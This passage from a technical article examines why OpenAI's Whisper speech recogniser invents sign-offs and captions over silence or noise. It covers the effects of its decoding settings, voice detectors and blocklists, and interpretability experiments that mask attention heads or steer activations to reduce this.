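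Radford and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings. It was 11.0% with greedy decoding and 10.6% with a beam search that kept five candidates. The retries did not change the reported rate for any collection. Dropping windows that looked silent lowered the average to 10.2%, and carrying text forward lowered it to 10.0%. These recordings are mostly speech, so the averages are a poor measure of how well the steps remove sign-offs.

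### Confident text over silence

Step 5 has two conditions because the no-speech probability is unreliable alone. The second presumably protects quiet speech. If someone mumbles and the model gives the words a fairly high probability, Whisper keeps the text even if the no-speech probability is high. A comment in OpenAI's code reads "don't skip if the logprob is high enough".

This works only if the model is unsure of the text it invents, and with a stock phrase it often won't be. Suppose Whisper gives a silent window a no-speech probability of 0.9 and then writes a sign-off with these invented probabilities (leaving out timestamps):

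| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| for | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| watching | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| ! | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| end | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| average | | −0.21 |

The average is well above −1, so the software keeps the sign-off, even though the model put the chance of no speech at 90%.

Only the first word in this example is very uncertain. Once the decoder has written "Thanks", the remaining tokens are almost certain, which raises the average. Even if the probability of "Thanks" were only 1%, the average would be −0.99 and the software would keep the sign-off. A single invented word is easier to filter out. If the model gave "so" a probability of 10% and the end token 80%, the average would be −1.26 and the software would drop the text. The rule is therefore least effective against familiar phrases of several words, which include most of the sign-offs and subtitle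 credits.

This fits the laboratory results for Whisper small. Its rate on city noise was about five times as high under the rule with both conditions as under the no-speech probability alone, although the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

*Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) gives this as one reason that changing the no-speech threshold sometimes has very little effect. In the example above, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 would change nothing, because the confidence condition would still keep the text. In the 2022 code, a user can switch off the log probability threshold, so that filtering depends only on the no-speech probability. That would remove the sign-off, along with any real speech that the model misclassifies as silence.

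### Whether Whisper can write nothing

The no-speech token would be the simplest output for a window the model classifies as silent, but OpenAI's software blocks it by default. The token is on a list that the decoder may never write, because the software collects its probability separately. Zolkepli is therefore right that Whisper can't emit a token for silence with these settings.

By default, Whisper cannot start its output with the end token or a blank space. The effect of this rule depends on whether the transcript has timestamps.

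Without timestamps, the ban on the end token applies to the first piece of text, so the decoder has to write at least one token. With timestamps, which OpenAI's software uses by default, the ban applies only to the first position, which always holds a start time. The decoder can then write the end token next and return an empty transcript. Training segments that ended partway through a caption may have given Whisper some examples of a start time followed directly by the end token.

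In the version without timestamps, banning the end token can make an unlikely hallucination certain. Suppose the model gives the end token 90%, "Thanks" 4%, and every other token less. The decoder would normally stop, but because the end token is banned, it writes "Thanks" and completes the phrase.

The ban also makes the model look more confident than it was. OpenAI's code removes forbidden tokens before it calculates the log probabilities, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The model gave writing nothing a probability of 90%, so removing that option raises "Thanks" from 4% to 40%. With the other probabilities from the table, the average log probability is −0.26, which is high enough for the sign-off to pass the skip rule.

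The same rescaling applies to a longer list of forbidden tokens. OpenAI's code suppresses musical notes, opening brackets and similar symbols to keep the decoder from writing speaker labels and descriptions such as "[Music]". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over a closing theme the model gives an opening bracket 60%, "Thanks" 15% and the end token 10%. With the bracket suppressed, the decoder writes the sign-off, so the rule may sometimes replace a harmless description with an invented sentence. This can happen with or without timestamps, and nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

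Whisper's limit on the first timestamp might make invented text more likely. Radford and colleagues found that the model sometimes skipped the first few words of a window, so they required the first start time to fall within the first second. If a window opens with twelve seconds of silence, the decoder still has to begin a caption near zero, where there is nothing to transcribe. The average word error rate was the same with and without the limit.

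How much the ban explains about models that always write something depends on each study's settings. Barański and colleagues used OpenAI's software with most settings at their defaults, which include timestamps, so the decoder could stop after the start time. It still wrote words on 40.3% of the speechless files, and the ban can't be responsible for those. The skip rule is another default, so it was presumably on too, which may help explain why their rate was much lower than those of teams that counted the unfiltered text.

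Zolkepli used greedy decoding but does not say whether he used timestamps or let the models produce the end token first. If he did neither, OpenAI's three models had to write something on every clip, and the 100% rates for "any output" would be inevitable.

His results for two other models, versions of Whisper that the company Mesolitica had trained further on Malay, count against this. One of them produced text for only 16.7% of the silent clips, which would have been impossible if a strict ban on empty transcripts had applied to every model. However, settings can differ between published models, so the ban could have applied to OpenAI's models and not to Mesolitica's.

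The ban could also explain the many one-word transcripts of city noise. If ending is the decoder's most likely choice but it must write one token first, it would produce something like "so" and then end. The ban can't fully explain those results either, because about 2% of the clips in one team's test came back with no text at all. Its effect could be measured by running the same model on the same silent clips with and without the ban, and with and without timestamps in each case. None of these studies reports doing so.

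### Retries and carried text

The retries in step 4 can make a stock phrase more likely to appear in the transcript. At temperatures above 0, the software picks tokens at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. The command-line version of the 2022 code draws five transcripts at each of these temperatures and keeps the one with the highest average log probability. If each draw has a 20% chance of producing "Thanks for watching!", there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will contain it. The software is then likely to keep the sign-off, because its predictable later words raise its average log probability. The sign-off also passes the confidence test, so the retries stop.

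In the 2022 code, retrying could make the software keep a window that the skip rule would otherwise have dropped. Suppose the no-speech probability is 0.9 and the first transcript is a jumble with an average log probability of −1.3. Both conditions for dropping the window hold, but the software tries again before it applies the rule. If a retry produces a sign-off with an average of −0.2, the second condition no longer holds and the software keeps the sign-off.

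OpenAI's later change, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, skips the retries when the first attempt already indicates silence. Its stated purpose was to save computation, since the no-speech probability doesn't depend on the random choices, but it should also keep the retries from letting sign-offs through.

That change introduced another problem, which OpenAI's *Bugfix* describes. The software now also treated a window as silent when decoding had failed because the text was repetitive, so it did not try again. The later skip rule dropped such text only if its average log probability was also low, but repetitive text often has a high one. Repetitive text produced from silence could therefore enter the transcript without a second attempt. After the correction, a window counts as silent only if decoding failed because the average log probability was too low.

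Setting the temperature to 0 in the Python version turns off retries. In the hosted service, the same setting makes the temperature rise automatically until the text meets certain thresholds, according to OpenAI's *Create transcription*. If the service already worked this way in 2023, random retries could explain why the same AphasiaBank segment produced a mention of softened butter in one run and egg wash in the next.

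Once the software accepts a sign-off, step 6 can spread it to later windows. The software withholds text produced at a temperature above 0.5, on the assumption that such text is unreliable, but it does not withhold a confident sign-off produced at temperature 0.

By default, Whisper still carries text forward from one window to the next. This makes the text more consistent between windows, but Mintlify's documentation of the current software lists repetition as a risk. Radford and colleagues found that carrying text forward lowered the average error rate slightly, but raised the rate from 4.61% to 6.16% on a set of clips from a late-night talk show.

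Popular AI suggests testing a problem recording by transcribing it again without the carried text. If the first invented phrase remains but the repetitions disappear, the carried text caused the repetitions but not the original phrase.

Barański and colleagues found that hallucinations increased sharply as files got longer. They took short recordings of speech, averaging ten seconds, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. When each addition lasted one second, their software detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files. The rate was 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty.

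Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra procedures for recordings longer than thirty seconds are partly responsible for the invented phrases. But a longer file is also more likely to contain a whole window without speech, which would raise the rate even if the software carried no text from one window to the next. They did not run the files with this carry-over switched off, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

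### More beams, more stock phrases

Radford and colleagues used five beams to reduce looping, which they found happened more often with greedy decoding. The default setting depends on how the user runs Whisper. Strout points out in *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* that the command-line tool sets several parameters for the user. One of them is the number of beams, which is five in the 2022 code, whereas the Python function uses greedy decoding unless the user changes it.

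Barański and colleagues tested Whisper with one, three and five beams, keeping the temperature at 0. They started from 80 recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds to them in every combination. They counted a transcript as a hallucination if it contained a loop or a phrase from a list they had made from Whisper's output on clips without speech.

They report the share of files with a detected hallucination, and the share of those files that had a listed phrase or a loop. Multiplying the two gives the share of all files that had a listed phrase or a loop. These figures are for sounds that did not overlap the speech, and one file can be counted in both of the last two columns.

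| Beams | Any detected hallucination | Listed phrase | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 14.8% | 15.2% |

With five beams, listed phrases became three times as common, while loops returned to their original rate. When the sounds also covered the speech, the share of files with listed phrases rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and the share with loops rose from 16.1% to 21.0%.

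This may be partly because OpenAI's software ranks candidates by their total log probability divided by their length. It therefore picks the text with the highest average log probability per token, which may not be the most likely text overall. Suppose "so" has a probability of 55% as the first word and the end token then has 60%, while "Thanks" has 30% and continues as in the earlier table. The complete transcripts then have probabilities of 33% for "so" and 21% for the sign-off. Greedy decoding writes "so", but beam search keeps both candidates, scores "so" at −1.11 and the sign-off at −0.39, and returns the sign-off.

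In a case like this, the extra beams change the wording without adding a hallucination. But "so" is too common a word to be on the researchers' list, so their software would detect nothing with one beam and a hallucination with five. Some of the rise from 19.5% to 28.2% may come from such changes, so the true rate of invented text could have risen less. Even so, changing a decoding setting alone produced more recognisable sign-offs.

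The experiment neither supports nor refutes OpenAI's reason for using beam search, which was to reduce looping. Radford and colleagues tested long recordings of talks, interviews and company calls, where a loop can begin in the middle of speech. Barański and colleagues used about ten seconds of speech with up to a minute of other sound, so beam search might reduce looping in the first case but not the second. Radford and colleagues also report only word error rates, so the size of the reduction they saw is unknown.

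With beam search, loops fell from 77.8% of detected hallucinations to 53.8% because the number of stock phrases grew. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that beam search worked.

### Removing the silence first

A voice activity detector runs before any of these steps. It finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and the software sends only those parts to Whisper. Barański and colleagues compared two detectors, WebRTC and Silero, with several other remedies. For this test they made new files in the same way, with sounds they had not used to build their phrase list. The table again covers sounds that did not overlap the speech.

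| Remedy | Files with a detected hallucination | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| skipping long silences around suspect text | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The word error rate without a remedy is above 100% because Whisper added so many words, mostly in loops.

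Using Silero removed 99% of the detected hallucinations without changing the model or its decoding settings, so nearly all the loops and listed phrases in these files came from the stretches without speech. Stray captions would produce this result, but so would a decoder that falls back on common text when it has nothing to transcribe.

After the detector removed non-speech sounds, a typical file contained about ten seconds of speech, and the software filled the remaining twenty seconds of the window with zeros. Whisper hardly ever added a listed phrase to these files, which counts somewhat against the idea that padding makes it write a sign-off. This evidence is limited because the researchers started with recordings that Whisper already transcribed correctly in padded windows.

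The choice of detector matters a great deal, as WebRTC removed fewer than half of the detected hallucinations. Missed speech is a more serious problem, because words that the detector removes never reach Whisper. The documentation page *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* explains that a segment starts when the estimated probability of speech passes a threshold, normally 0.5, and continues until the probability has stayed below 0.35 for a set time. The software then discards any segment shorter than a minimum length. A faint "yes" might never reach the threshold, and a clipped one might be too short to keep.

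Voice detectors are probably most likely to miss people with weak or halting speech. In the AphasiaBank interviews, for example, some of the supposedly non-vocal audio may have been faint speech. Popular AI recommends checking that a detector keeps quiet voices and short replies before relying on it.

The 8.0% word error rate with Silero is a rough upper limit on the damage in this test. Whisper had made no errors on the original speech, so the 8.0% must come from lost words, new recognition errors or remaining invented text. Also removing loops and listed phrases lowered the rate to 6.5%. Barański and colleagues don't break down the remaining errors by cause.

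Detectors also don't always prevent sign-offs, as FlippFuzz found when the chunks still contained silence. Many users may not have a detector running. Cloudflare, which hosts OpenAI's turbo model for other companies, offers a voice activity filter but leaves it off by default.

The remedy in the second row is an option in newer versions of OpenAI's software. According to Mintlify, the program looks for words with an odd duration or a low probability, and skips any silence around them that is longer than a chosen limit. On the files from the beam experiment, a limit of twenty seconds reduced loops from about 15.2% of files with greedy decoding to 10.9%. Listed phrases fell only from 4.9% to 4.2%, perhaps because the words in a fluent sign-off at a normal speaking pace are not odd or improbable enough to be flagged.

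### Deleting known phrases

A blocklist works on the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues first remove loops and then delete the phrases on their list. The hallucination rate of 0.0% in the table is guaranteed, because the researchers count loops and listed phrases as hallucinations and this method deletes exactly those. The word error rate is a fairer measure, and it fell from 104.8% to 17.1%, though the researchers don't report how much of that drop came from removing loops.

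The list has to leave out anything people often say. Barański and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how common each text is in ordinary English, and kept only unusual ones that Whisper had produced more than four times on speechless clips. The list includes "Thanks for watching" and the Amara credit but omits "Thank you", which made up about a quarter of all the hallucinations. Of the 15 most common texts, 11 are too ordinary to include, and those 11 account for 39% of the hallucinations on speechless clips.

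A longer blocklist would catch more of these phrases but would also delete more real speech. Even the short list deletes "Thanks for watching" when a presenter actually says it. Zolkepli, whose much longer list also matched some transcripts of clips with speech, concludes that a blocklist works only if something else has already established that the audio is blank.

Barański and colleagues suggest checking a phrase against the recording before deleting it, by aligning its individual speech sounds with the audio. Very low probabilities or implausible durations suggest that nobody said it. This check takes more computing time. They also suggest adapting the list of phrases to delete to the job. Someone transcribing a doctor can safely delete every line that begins "subtitles by".

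The success of such a short list fits the counts of repeated phrases, but it can't show how Whisper learned them.

### Whether the fault is in the weights

Zolkepli concludes that the habit is "in the weights" (the model's parameters), "not in the decoding loop". He points out that companies often run Whisper on other software, such as vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. By his account, vLLM has no thresholds for no-speech probability, log probability or repetition, and no setting for carrying text forward, so fixes that depend on those settings are unavailable there.

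His experiments support part of the claim. In his main test, which used greedy decoding and no retries, OpenAI's models wrote text on every speechless clip, and most clips were too short for text carried over from earlier audio to matter. Whisper can therefore invent text without beam search, random retries or an earlier sign-off. Mesolitica's further training also cut the rate of invented text on silence from 100% to 16.7%. If the decoding settings were the same for both models, the difference must come from the weights.

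But Zolkepli did not vary the decoding. He had designed a comparison of 34 configurations, covering beam width, retries and repetition penalties, but had not yet run it. Greedy decoding may still include the rule against stopping immediately, and he does not report that setting. The decoding loop can make a large difference, since in the beam experiment the share of files with listed phrases rose from about one in twenty to one in seven with the same weights.

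He also overstates what a company loses by changing software. Detectors and blocklists, which he counts among the lost remedies, work with any serving program because a detector runs before Whisper and a blocklist runs after it. A program that carries no text forward also couldn't spread a phrase from one window to the next.

The phrases have to come from the model's weights. No threshold or beam setting contains the name Amara.org, and the decoder can write it over silence only because the model gives those tokens a substantial probability there. The decoding loop affects how often such a phrase is chosen and whether the software then removes it. If the software strictly forbids stopping, even a model that gives the end token 90% on silence could produce sign-offs. A good detector could also hide the problem in a model that gives the sign-off a higher probability than stopping. A hallucination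 rate therefore describes a model together with its software, and researchers have to hold the software fixed and change the networks to find out what the model itself has learned.

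## Where in the network the phrases arise

Each layer of Whisper passes its results to the next as lists of numbers called activations, each 1,280 numbers long in large-v3. The encoder has one list for each time step, and the decoder has one for each token. Every layer calculates a change to these lists and adds it. After the last layer, the decoder converts the newest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

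The attention heads in a layer carry information from one position to another. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can read, then takes a weighted sum of the information there. Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, which read the tokens so far, and 20 cross-attention heads, which read the encoder's features. Across 32 layers, that makes 640 heads of each kind. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

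Researchers can test what an attention head contributes by masking it, or replacing its output with zeros. If the model then writes less text over noise, the head was helping to produce that text. Researchers can also add components to the activations or remove them. These changes apply only while the model runs and leave OpenAI's trained weights unchanged.

### Recognition without a decoder

Another approach is to compare Whisper with a model that has no decoder, such as Conformer-CTC-Large. When Wang and colleagues tested both on clips of city noise, Conformer-CTC-Large wrote text for 13.52% of the clips and Whisper for 99.97%. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model labels each short frame of sound with a token or a blank. The software then merges neighbouring copies of the same token and deletes the blanks, so six frames labelled "blank, so, so, blank, blank, blank"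 become the transcript "so".

Many labellings can produce the same text, so the probability of a text is a sum over all of them:

p(text | sound) = Σ p(label₁ | sound) × p(label₂ | sound) × … × p(labelₙ | sound)

A CTC model's transcript is empty only if every frame is labelled blank. Greedy decoding picks the most likely label in each frame, so the model writes nothing as long as that label is always the blank. To write "Thanks for watching", the model would have to rate a word as more likely than the blank in at least three frames. Unlike in Whisper, choosing "Thanks" in one frame does not make "for" more likely in a later one.

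Conformer-CTC's different training data could still explain its low rate. Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2024), in *OWSM-CTC*, made a fairer comparison. They trained a CTC model on the same 180,000 hours of public audio as OWSM v3.1, an imitation of Whisper that has both an encoder and a decoder. Each model has about a billion parameters. Given 5, 10 and 20 seconds of random noise, OWSM v3.1 wrote "thank you" twice and "(Applause)" once, while the CTC model wrote little except punctuation. (Whisper large-v3 wrote "Fjell", which is Norwegian for "mountain", then "Fusilet" and "Rekordverk".)

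The two OWSM models had the same training data, so the difference in what they wrote suggests that the phrases arise in the decoder. But three noise clips are very few, and the models also differ in details such as frame length. Their training data came from more than 25 published speech collections, so a model can learn to write "thank you" over noise without Whisper's captions, although those collections may have mismatched transcripts of their own.

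CTC training may help because it includes so many examples of blank output. Each frame in this model lasts 80 milliseconds, so a thirty-second window has 375 frames. If someone says 75 words in that time, the transcript needs perhaps 100 tokens, and many of the other frames will be blanks. Every pause in an ordinary recording can therefore teach the model to label silence as blank. Whisper learns to return an empty transcript only from whole segments whose transcripts are empty.

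The decoder also affects how often the output loops. Peng and colleagues used the OWSM models to translate 286,000 recordings and counted outputs in which a string of up to ten characters occurred at least five times in a row. OWSM v3.1 produced 2,448 such outputs with greedy decoding and 630 with five beams, while the CTC model produced three. Beam search removed about three-quarters of the loops on speech, which supports OpenAI's reason for using it.

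### Masking heads in the decoder

Wang and colleagues suspected that a few self-attention heads in large-v3's decoder caused most of the text it produced from noise. They masked one head number at a time, from 0 to 19, and ran the model on UrbanSound8K each time. Masking head 1 reduced the rate of such text the most, by more than 30%. They then masked the most effective numbers together and measured how much this harmed recognition of real speech, using LibriSpeech's clean and harder recordings.

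| Masked heads | Noise clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that "3 of the 20 heads" account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but they don't specify a layer. When they later retrained the same heads, they specified heads 1, 6 and 11 of each decoder layer, so they presumably masked those heads in all 32 layers too, which makes 96 heads out of 640. Nothing in training keeps the heads in a consistent order across layers, so head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Each number therefore refers to a more or less arbitrary set of 32 heads, and the effect could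 come from only a few of the 96.

The 75% also cannot be divided among the three heads. Masking head 1 in addition to the other two lowers the hallucination rate by a further 33 percentage points. The corresponding drop is 46 points for head 6 and 26 for head 11. These drops add up to 105 points, but masking all three heads lowers the rate by only 76.

Masking any of the 12 least harmful head numbers raised the rate, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that those heads are robust to noise. But the unmasked model already produced text for all but three clips, so the increase was at most three clips.

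The researchers chose the heads and measured the effect on the same clips, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be on new recordings. There are 1,140 ways to choose three head numbers out of 20, and results for some of the other sets would show how unusual this one is. General damage to the model is not a good explanation for the effect, because masking head 0 as well made real transcripts far worse but slightly increased the share of noise clips that produced text.

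Because the word "so" was the transcript for only 55.2% of the clips, at least another 20% of the clips must have lost some other text. Wang and colleagues do not list the phrases that remained, so the masking might have affected sign-offs more or less than other text.

The masked model returned nothing for 76% of the clips, so the software must have allowed it to stop without writing anything. If the settings were the same throughout, the ban on ending immediately cannot explain the original 99.97%.

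Self-attention heads read tokens and have no direct access to the encoder's features. When the decoder chooses its first word, the only tokens it has are control tokens, such as the one for English. The masked heads may therefore have been passing on the information that a transcript normally follows a language token, without which the model would be more likely to stop. This explanation would fit the training format, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

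### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination before the decoder starts. For each encoder layer, they averaged a clip's activations over time and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the clip would count as a hallucination. None of the clips contained speech, so the regression had to separate those that passed Whisper's two thresholds from those that its filter would reject.

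They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random hallucinating clip gets a higher score than a random rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With features from a sparse autoencoder (explained below), the score on new clips averaged 0.80 across large-v3's layers, and deeper layers did better. A classifier trained only on WHAM! noise scored 0.59 on FSD50K, so the signs of hallucination in one kind of noise do not reliably predict it in another.

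Under greedy decoding with the same settings, only the encoder's features vary from clip to clip, so they determine everything the decoder writes and must differ between the two groups. Aparin and colleagues show that a weighted sum of those features can detect part of the difference. They call the groups linearly separable, but the score would be 1 if the groups were fully separable.

They then tried to change the decoder's output by changing features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations in a form that is easier to interpret. They used one because a single number in the original list can help represent many different sounds. For large-v3, the autoencoder converts the 1,280 numbers at each time step into 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at once, and can convert them back. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*,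 had trained these autoencoders and found features for laughter, whispering and environmental noise. When they repeated the training from a different random start, slightly more than half of the features stayed consistent, so which features an autoencoder learns depends partly on chance.

To steer the model, the researchers took the ten features with the largest weights in the hallucination classifier and changed each one at every time step:

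new value = old value + α × *s* × average value

Here *s* is −1 for a feature that makes a hallucination more likely and +1 for one that makes it less likely. With α set to 5, a harmful feature that averages 0.2 goes down by 1.0. The autoencoder then converts the features back into 1,280 numbers, which replace the originals.

The table gives the results for large-v3. "Direct steering" skips the autoencoder and adds twice the average difference between the two groups to the activations.

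| Method | Speechless clips that count as hallucinations | English word error rate, clean / harder | Chinese character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.88% | 2.11% / 4.02% | 9.29% |
| direct steering, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% / 6.73% | 5.62% |
| autoencoder, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% / 4.87% | 42.87% |
| autoencoder, layers 26 and 32 (α = 3.5) | 27.33% | 3.70% / 7.58% | 59.92% |

The steering that gives the lowest hallucination rate, 27.33%, also makes transcripts of real speech much worse. Steering only the last layer reduces hallucinations nearly as much and does much less damage to English, but both versions make Chinese transcripts close to useless. Aparin and colleagues think the autoencoder had probably not seen Chinese speech in training. Even without steering, passing the activations through it roughly doubled the Chinese error rate, on average over the layers, and lowered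 the hallucination rate to 78.73%. Some of the reduction may therefore come from imperfect reconstruction rather than from the ten features.

Error rates on speech are essential for judging whether steering works. Steering the first encoder layer of Whisper small cut the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 0.89%, but it also broke the model, raising the word error rate to 124%.

Aparin and colleagues again used Whisper's two confidence scores to decide which clips counted as hallucinations, so a steered model could still write "thank you" over the sound of a jackhammer without that clip being counted. Wang and colleagues counted hallucinations from the text itself, so their masking results are better evidence that the model had stopped writing.

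### Removing directions from the decoder

In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervene in the decoder's activations. They first ran Whisper on 1,200 speechless clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded a decoder layer's activations for clips that produced a hallucinated transcript and for clips that Whisper correctly rejected.
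2. They paired the clips from the two groups and subtracted one set of activations from the other.
3. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, to find the directions that best captured these differences.
4. During transcription, they removed the part of the activations that lay along those directions.

For an activation list *h* and a matrix *B* whose rows are the chosen directions, the last step is

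*h*′ = *h* − α(*hB*ᵀ)*B*

Suppose the list had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction was (1, 0). With α = 1 the result is (0, 4), and with α = 0.5 it is (1.5, 4). For large-v3, the researchers set α to 1 and removed four directions out of 1,280 in layer 28.

The projection was tested in two versions. The always-on version applies it to every recording. The gated version first runs Whisper normally, then repeats the decoding with the projection only if the no-speech probability was at least 0.05. Both keep the no-speech threshold of 0.6.

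| Test of large-v3 | Original | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, new clips with text | 44.25% | 1.50% | 8.38% |
| UrbanSound8K, clips with text | 76.08% | 0.87% | 2.74% |
| FSD50K, clips with text | 21.35% | 0.18% | 1.15% |
| Word error rate, clean speech | 4.06% | 12.95% | 6.17% |
| Word error rate, harder speech | 5.87% | 13.13% | 6.57% |
| Clean speech rejected | 0.04% | 10.50% | 2.86% |
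| Harder speech rejected | 0.00% | 11.47% | 1.40% |

(The original FSD50K figure is doubtful for another reason besides its match with Whisper small's. The paper gives 21.43% for a threshold of 0.5, although a stricter filter can only remove more text.)

The software originally rejected one of the 2,620 clean recordings. It rejected about 75 with the gated version and 275 with the always-on version. The recordings are of people reading audiobooks aloud, so it could reject more speech from quiet or halting speakers.

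The projection reduces hallucinations by raising the no-speech probability on speechless clips, so the filter discards more text. The error rates on speech fit this explanation. Rejecting 2.86% of the speech recordings would add nearly three points to the word error rate if those recordings were of average length, and the actual rise was 2.1 points. Rejection alone could therefore explain the whole rise, and Whisper probably transcribed the remaining recordings about as well as before.

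Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 on its own reduced the average rate over the three collections only from 47.23% to 45.99%, so the projection must change the probabilities considerably. This is expected because the researchers looked for directions that separate rejected clips from the others, and the filter had rejected clips for their high no-speech probability, so the four directions may have more to do with detecting speech than with any particular phrase.

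The phrase may remain after the projection. OpenAI's own software might still keep a confident sign-off because it also checks the average log probability.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on large-v3's decoder activations for 400 clips with speech and 400 without. Whisper had transcribed every speechless clip as coherent words, yet the classifiers separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28. This is further evidence that the decoder has usable information about the absence of speech, but it is inconclusive because the activations came from the final token, after the decoder had written its text. A classifier could have succeeded by distinguishing invented phrases from ordinary sentences, without any information about the sound.

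The projection's effect also depends on the layer, with little change in the hallucination rate from early decoder layers and a large reduction from middle and late ones. In Whisper small, removing a single direction in layer 10 cut the rate on ESC-50 from 23.50% to 1.50%. In the medium model, projecting in two layers worked better than in one, lowering the rate from 2.75% to 0.13%, but the share of clean speech rejected rose from 4.07% to 11.07%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala take this as a sign that the relevant directions are spread over several layers.

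### The head that controls loops

Glazer and colleagues also looked for the source of loops, using 102 English and Japanese speech recordings that tended to make large-v3 repeat itself. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of the self-attention, cross-attention or feed-forward part with either zeros or the output from a recording that caused no loop.

Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped the loop in 76% of cases, and replacing it in layer 18 stopped the loop in another 13%. Changing only head 13 in layer 18, one of 640 heads, suppressed repetition by 78.1%, whereas Wang and colleagues masked numbered sets of heads. Changes to self-attention and the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect.

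Glazer and colleagues suggest that a loop starts when cross-attention stops tracking the audio. In an example they analysed, cross-attention activity in layer 18 started strong and declined as the repetition continued, while self-attention activity stayed high. If the decoder no longer tracks the audio, it predicts the next word based mainly on the words it has just written.

This does not explain the sign-offs, because Whisper can write "Thanks for watching" once and stop. The two failures also respond to different interventions. Masking self-attention heads reduced text over noise but not loops, though the comparison is imperfect because Glazer and colleagues changed one layer at a time and Wang and colleagues probably changed all 32.

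Turbo gives another reason to treat loops separately from words written over silence. In Zolkepli's test on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, turbo looped on 4.7% of clips and large-v3 on 0.9%, but the two models wrote words over silence almost equally often. Cutting the decoder to four layers and retraining it apparently made loops much more common but barely changed how often the model writes over silence.

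Turbo also complicates the finding about head 13. It loops more than large-v3, yet it does not have that head unless layer 18 was one of the four layers OpenAI kept. The head may be needed for many of large-v3's loops, but a smaller decoder can evidently produce loops without it.

### Where a change works and where a phrase is stored

Changes to the encoder, to self-attention heads and to a late decoder layer all reduce hallucinations. These findings are compatible because information about the sound passes from the encoder through cross-attention into the decoder's later layers, and a change anywhere along this route can affect the output.

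Another experiment by Glazer and colleagues shows this for a different kind of error. They gave Whisper synthetic speech containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice", which it might transcribe as "white rice". Whisper made 153 such errors. They then replaced activations in different parts of the network with activations from white noise. Changes in the encoder corrected 130 errors and changes in the decoder corrected 126. Together they corrected 136, so 120 could be corrected from either side. A researcher who tested only the encoder or only the decoder might therefore have blamed that part for most of the errors.

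In language models, too, locating a fact does not reliably show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) located 652 facts in the language model GPT-J using causal tracing, which changes activations to see which layers matter for an answer. It then compared these locations with the layers where researchers could edit a fact. The two were essentially unrelated, and editing often worked in layers other than those where tracing had placed the fact.

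Whether Whisper writes anything is a separate question from which words it writes. An intervention that makes the decoder stop at once removes "so", "thank you" and every subtitle credit together, so it doesn't show where the network stores any one of them.

Qwen2-Audio, a model from another developer, provides better evidence of where the wording comes from, because it combines large-v3's encoder with a different decoder. Using 400 recordings of speech, Glazer and colleagues gave this decoder features from intermediate encoder layers, which it had not learned to interpret. For 390 of the recordings, it produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer. They think the phrase may come from a collection of acted emotional speech. Since a different decoder produced its own stock phrase with the same encoder, the wording probably depends on the decoder and its training.

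Whisper's own decoder behaved differently in this test. With features from the first 22 encoder layers, it mostly wrote nothing or a punctuation mark. With features from somewhat later layers, it sometimes began correctly and then continued with an unrelated sentence, and from layer 27 it often looped. If Whisper wrote common phrases whenever the features were uninformative, it should have written many of them with features from the early layers. The result fits better with the explanation that Whisper learned to write sign-offs for particular kinds of sound, including silence. But the decoder never received features from these intermediate layers in training, so this test may not show how Whisper responds to a quiet room.

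Whisper does not seem to need most of its decoder layers to produce the stock phrases. The turbo model still writes them, although it lacks at least 84 of the 96 attention heads that Wang and colleagues masked. However, its remaining layers could have relearned the phrases during its extra training. The feed-forward parts may also contribute, since Zolkepli's retraining generally removed more invented text when it changed both those parts and the attention heads than when it changed the heads alone.

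To locate a phrase in the network, researchers could give the decoder the words "Thanks for" over a silent clip and look for components whose removal makes "watching" less likely. They would then need to repeat the test with a recording of someone saying "Thanks for watching". If removing a component also prevented Whisper from transcribing the spoken phrase, that component would probably store the wording itself. If the removal affected only the silent clip, the component would more likely be part of the link between silence and the phrase.

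## What happens when the training data are changed

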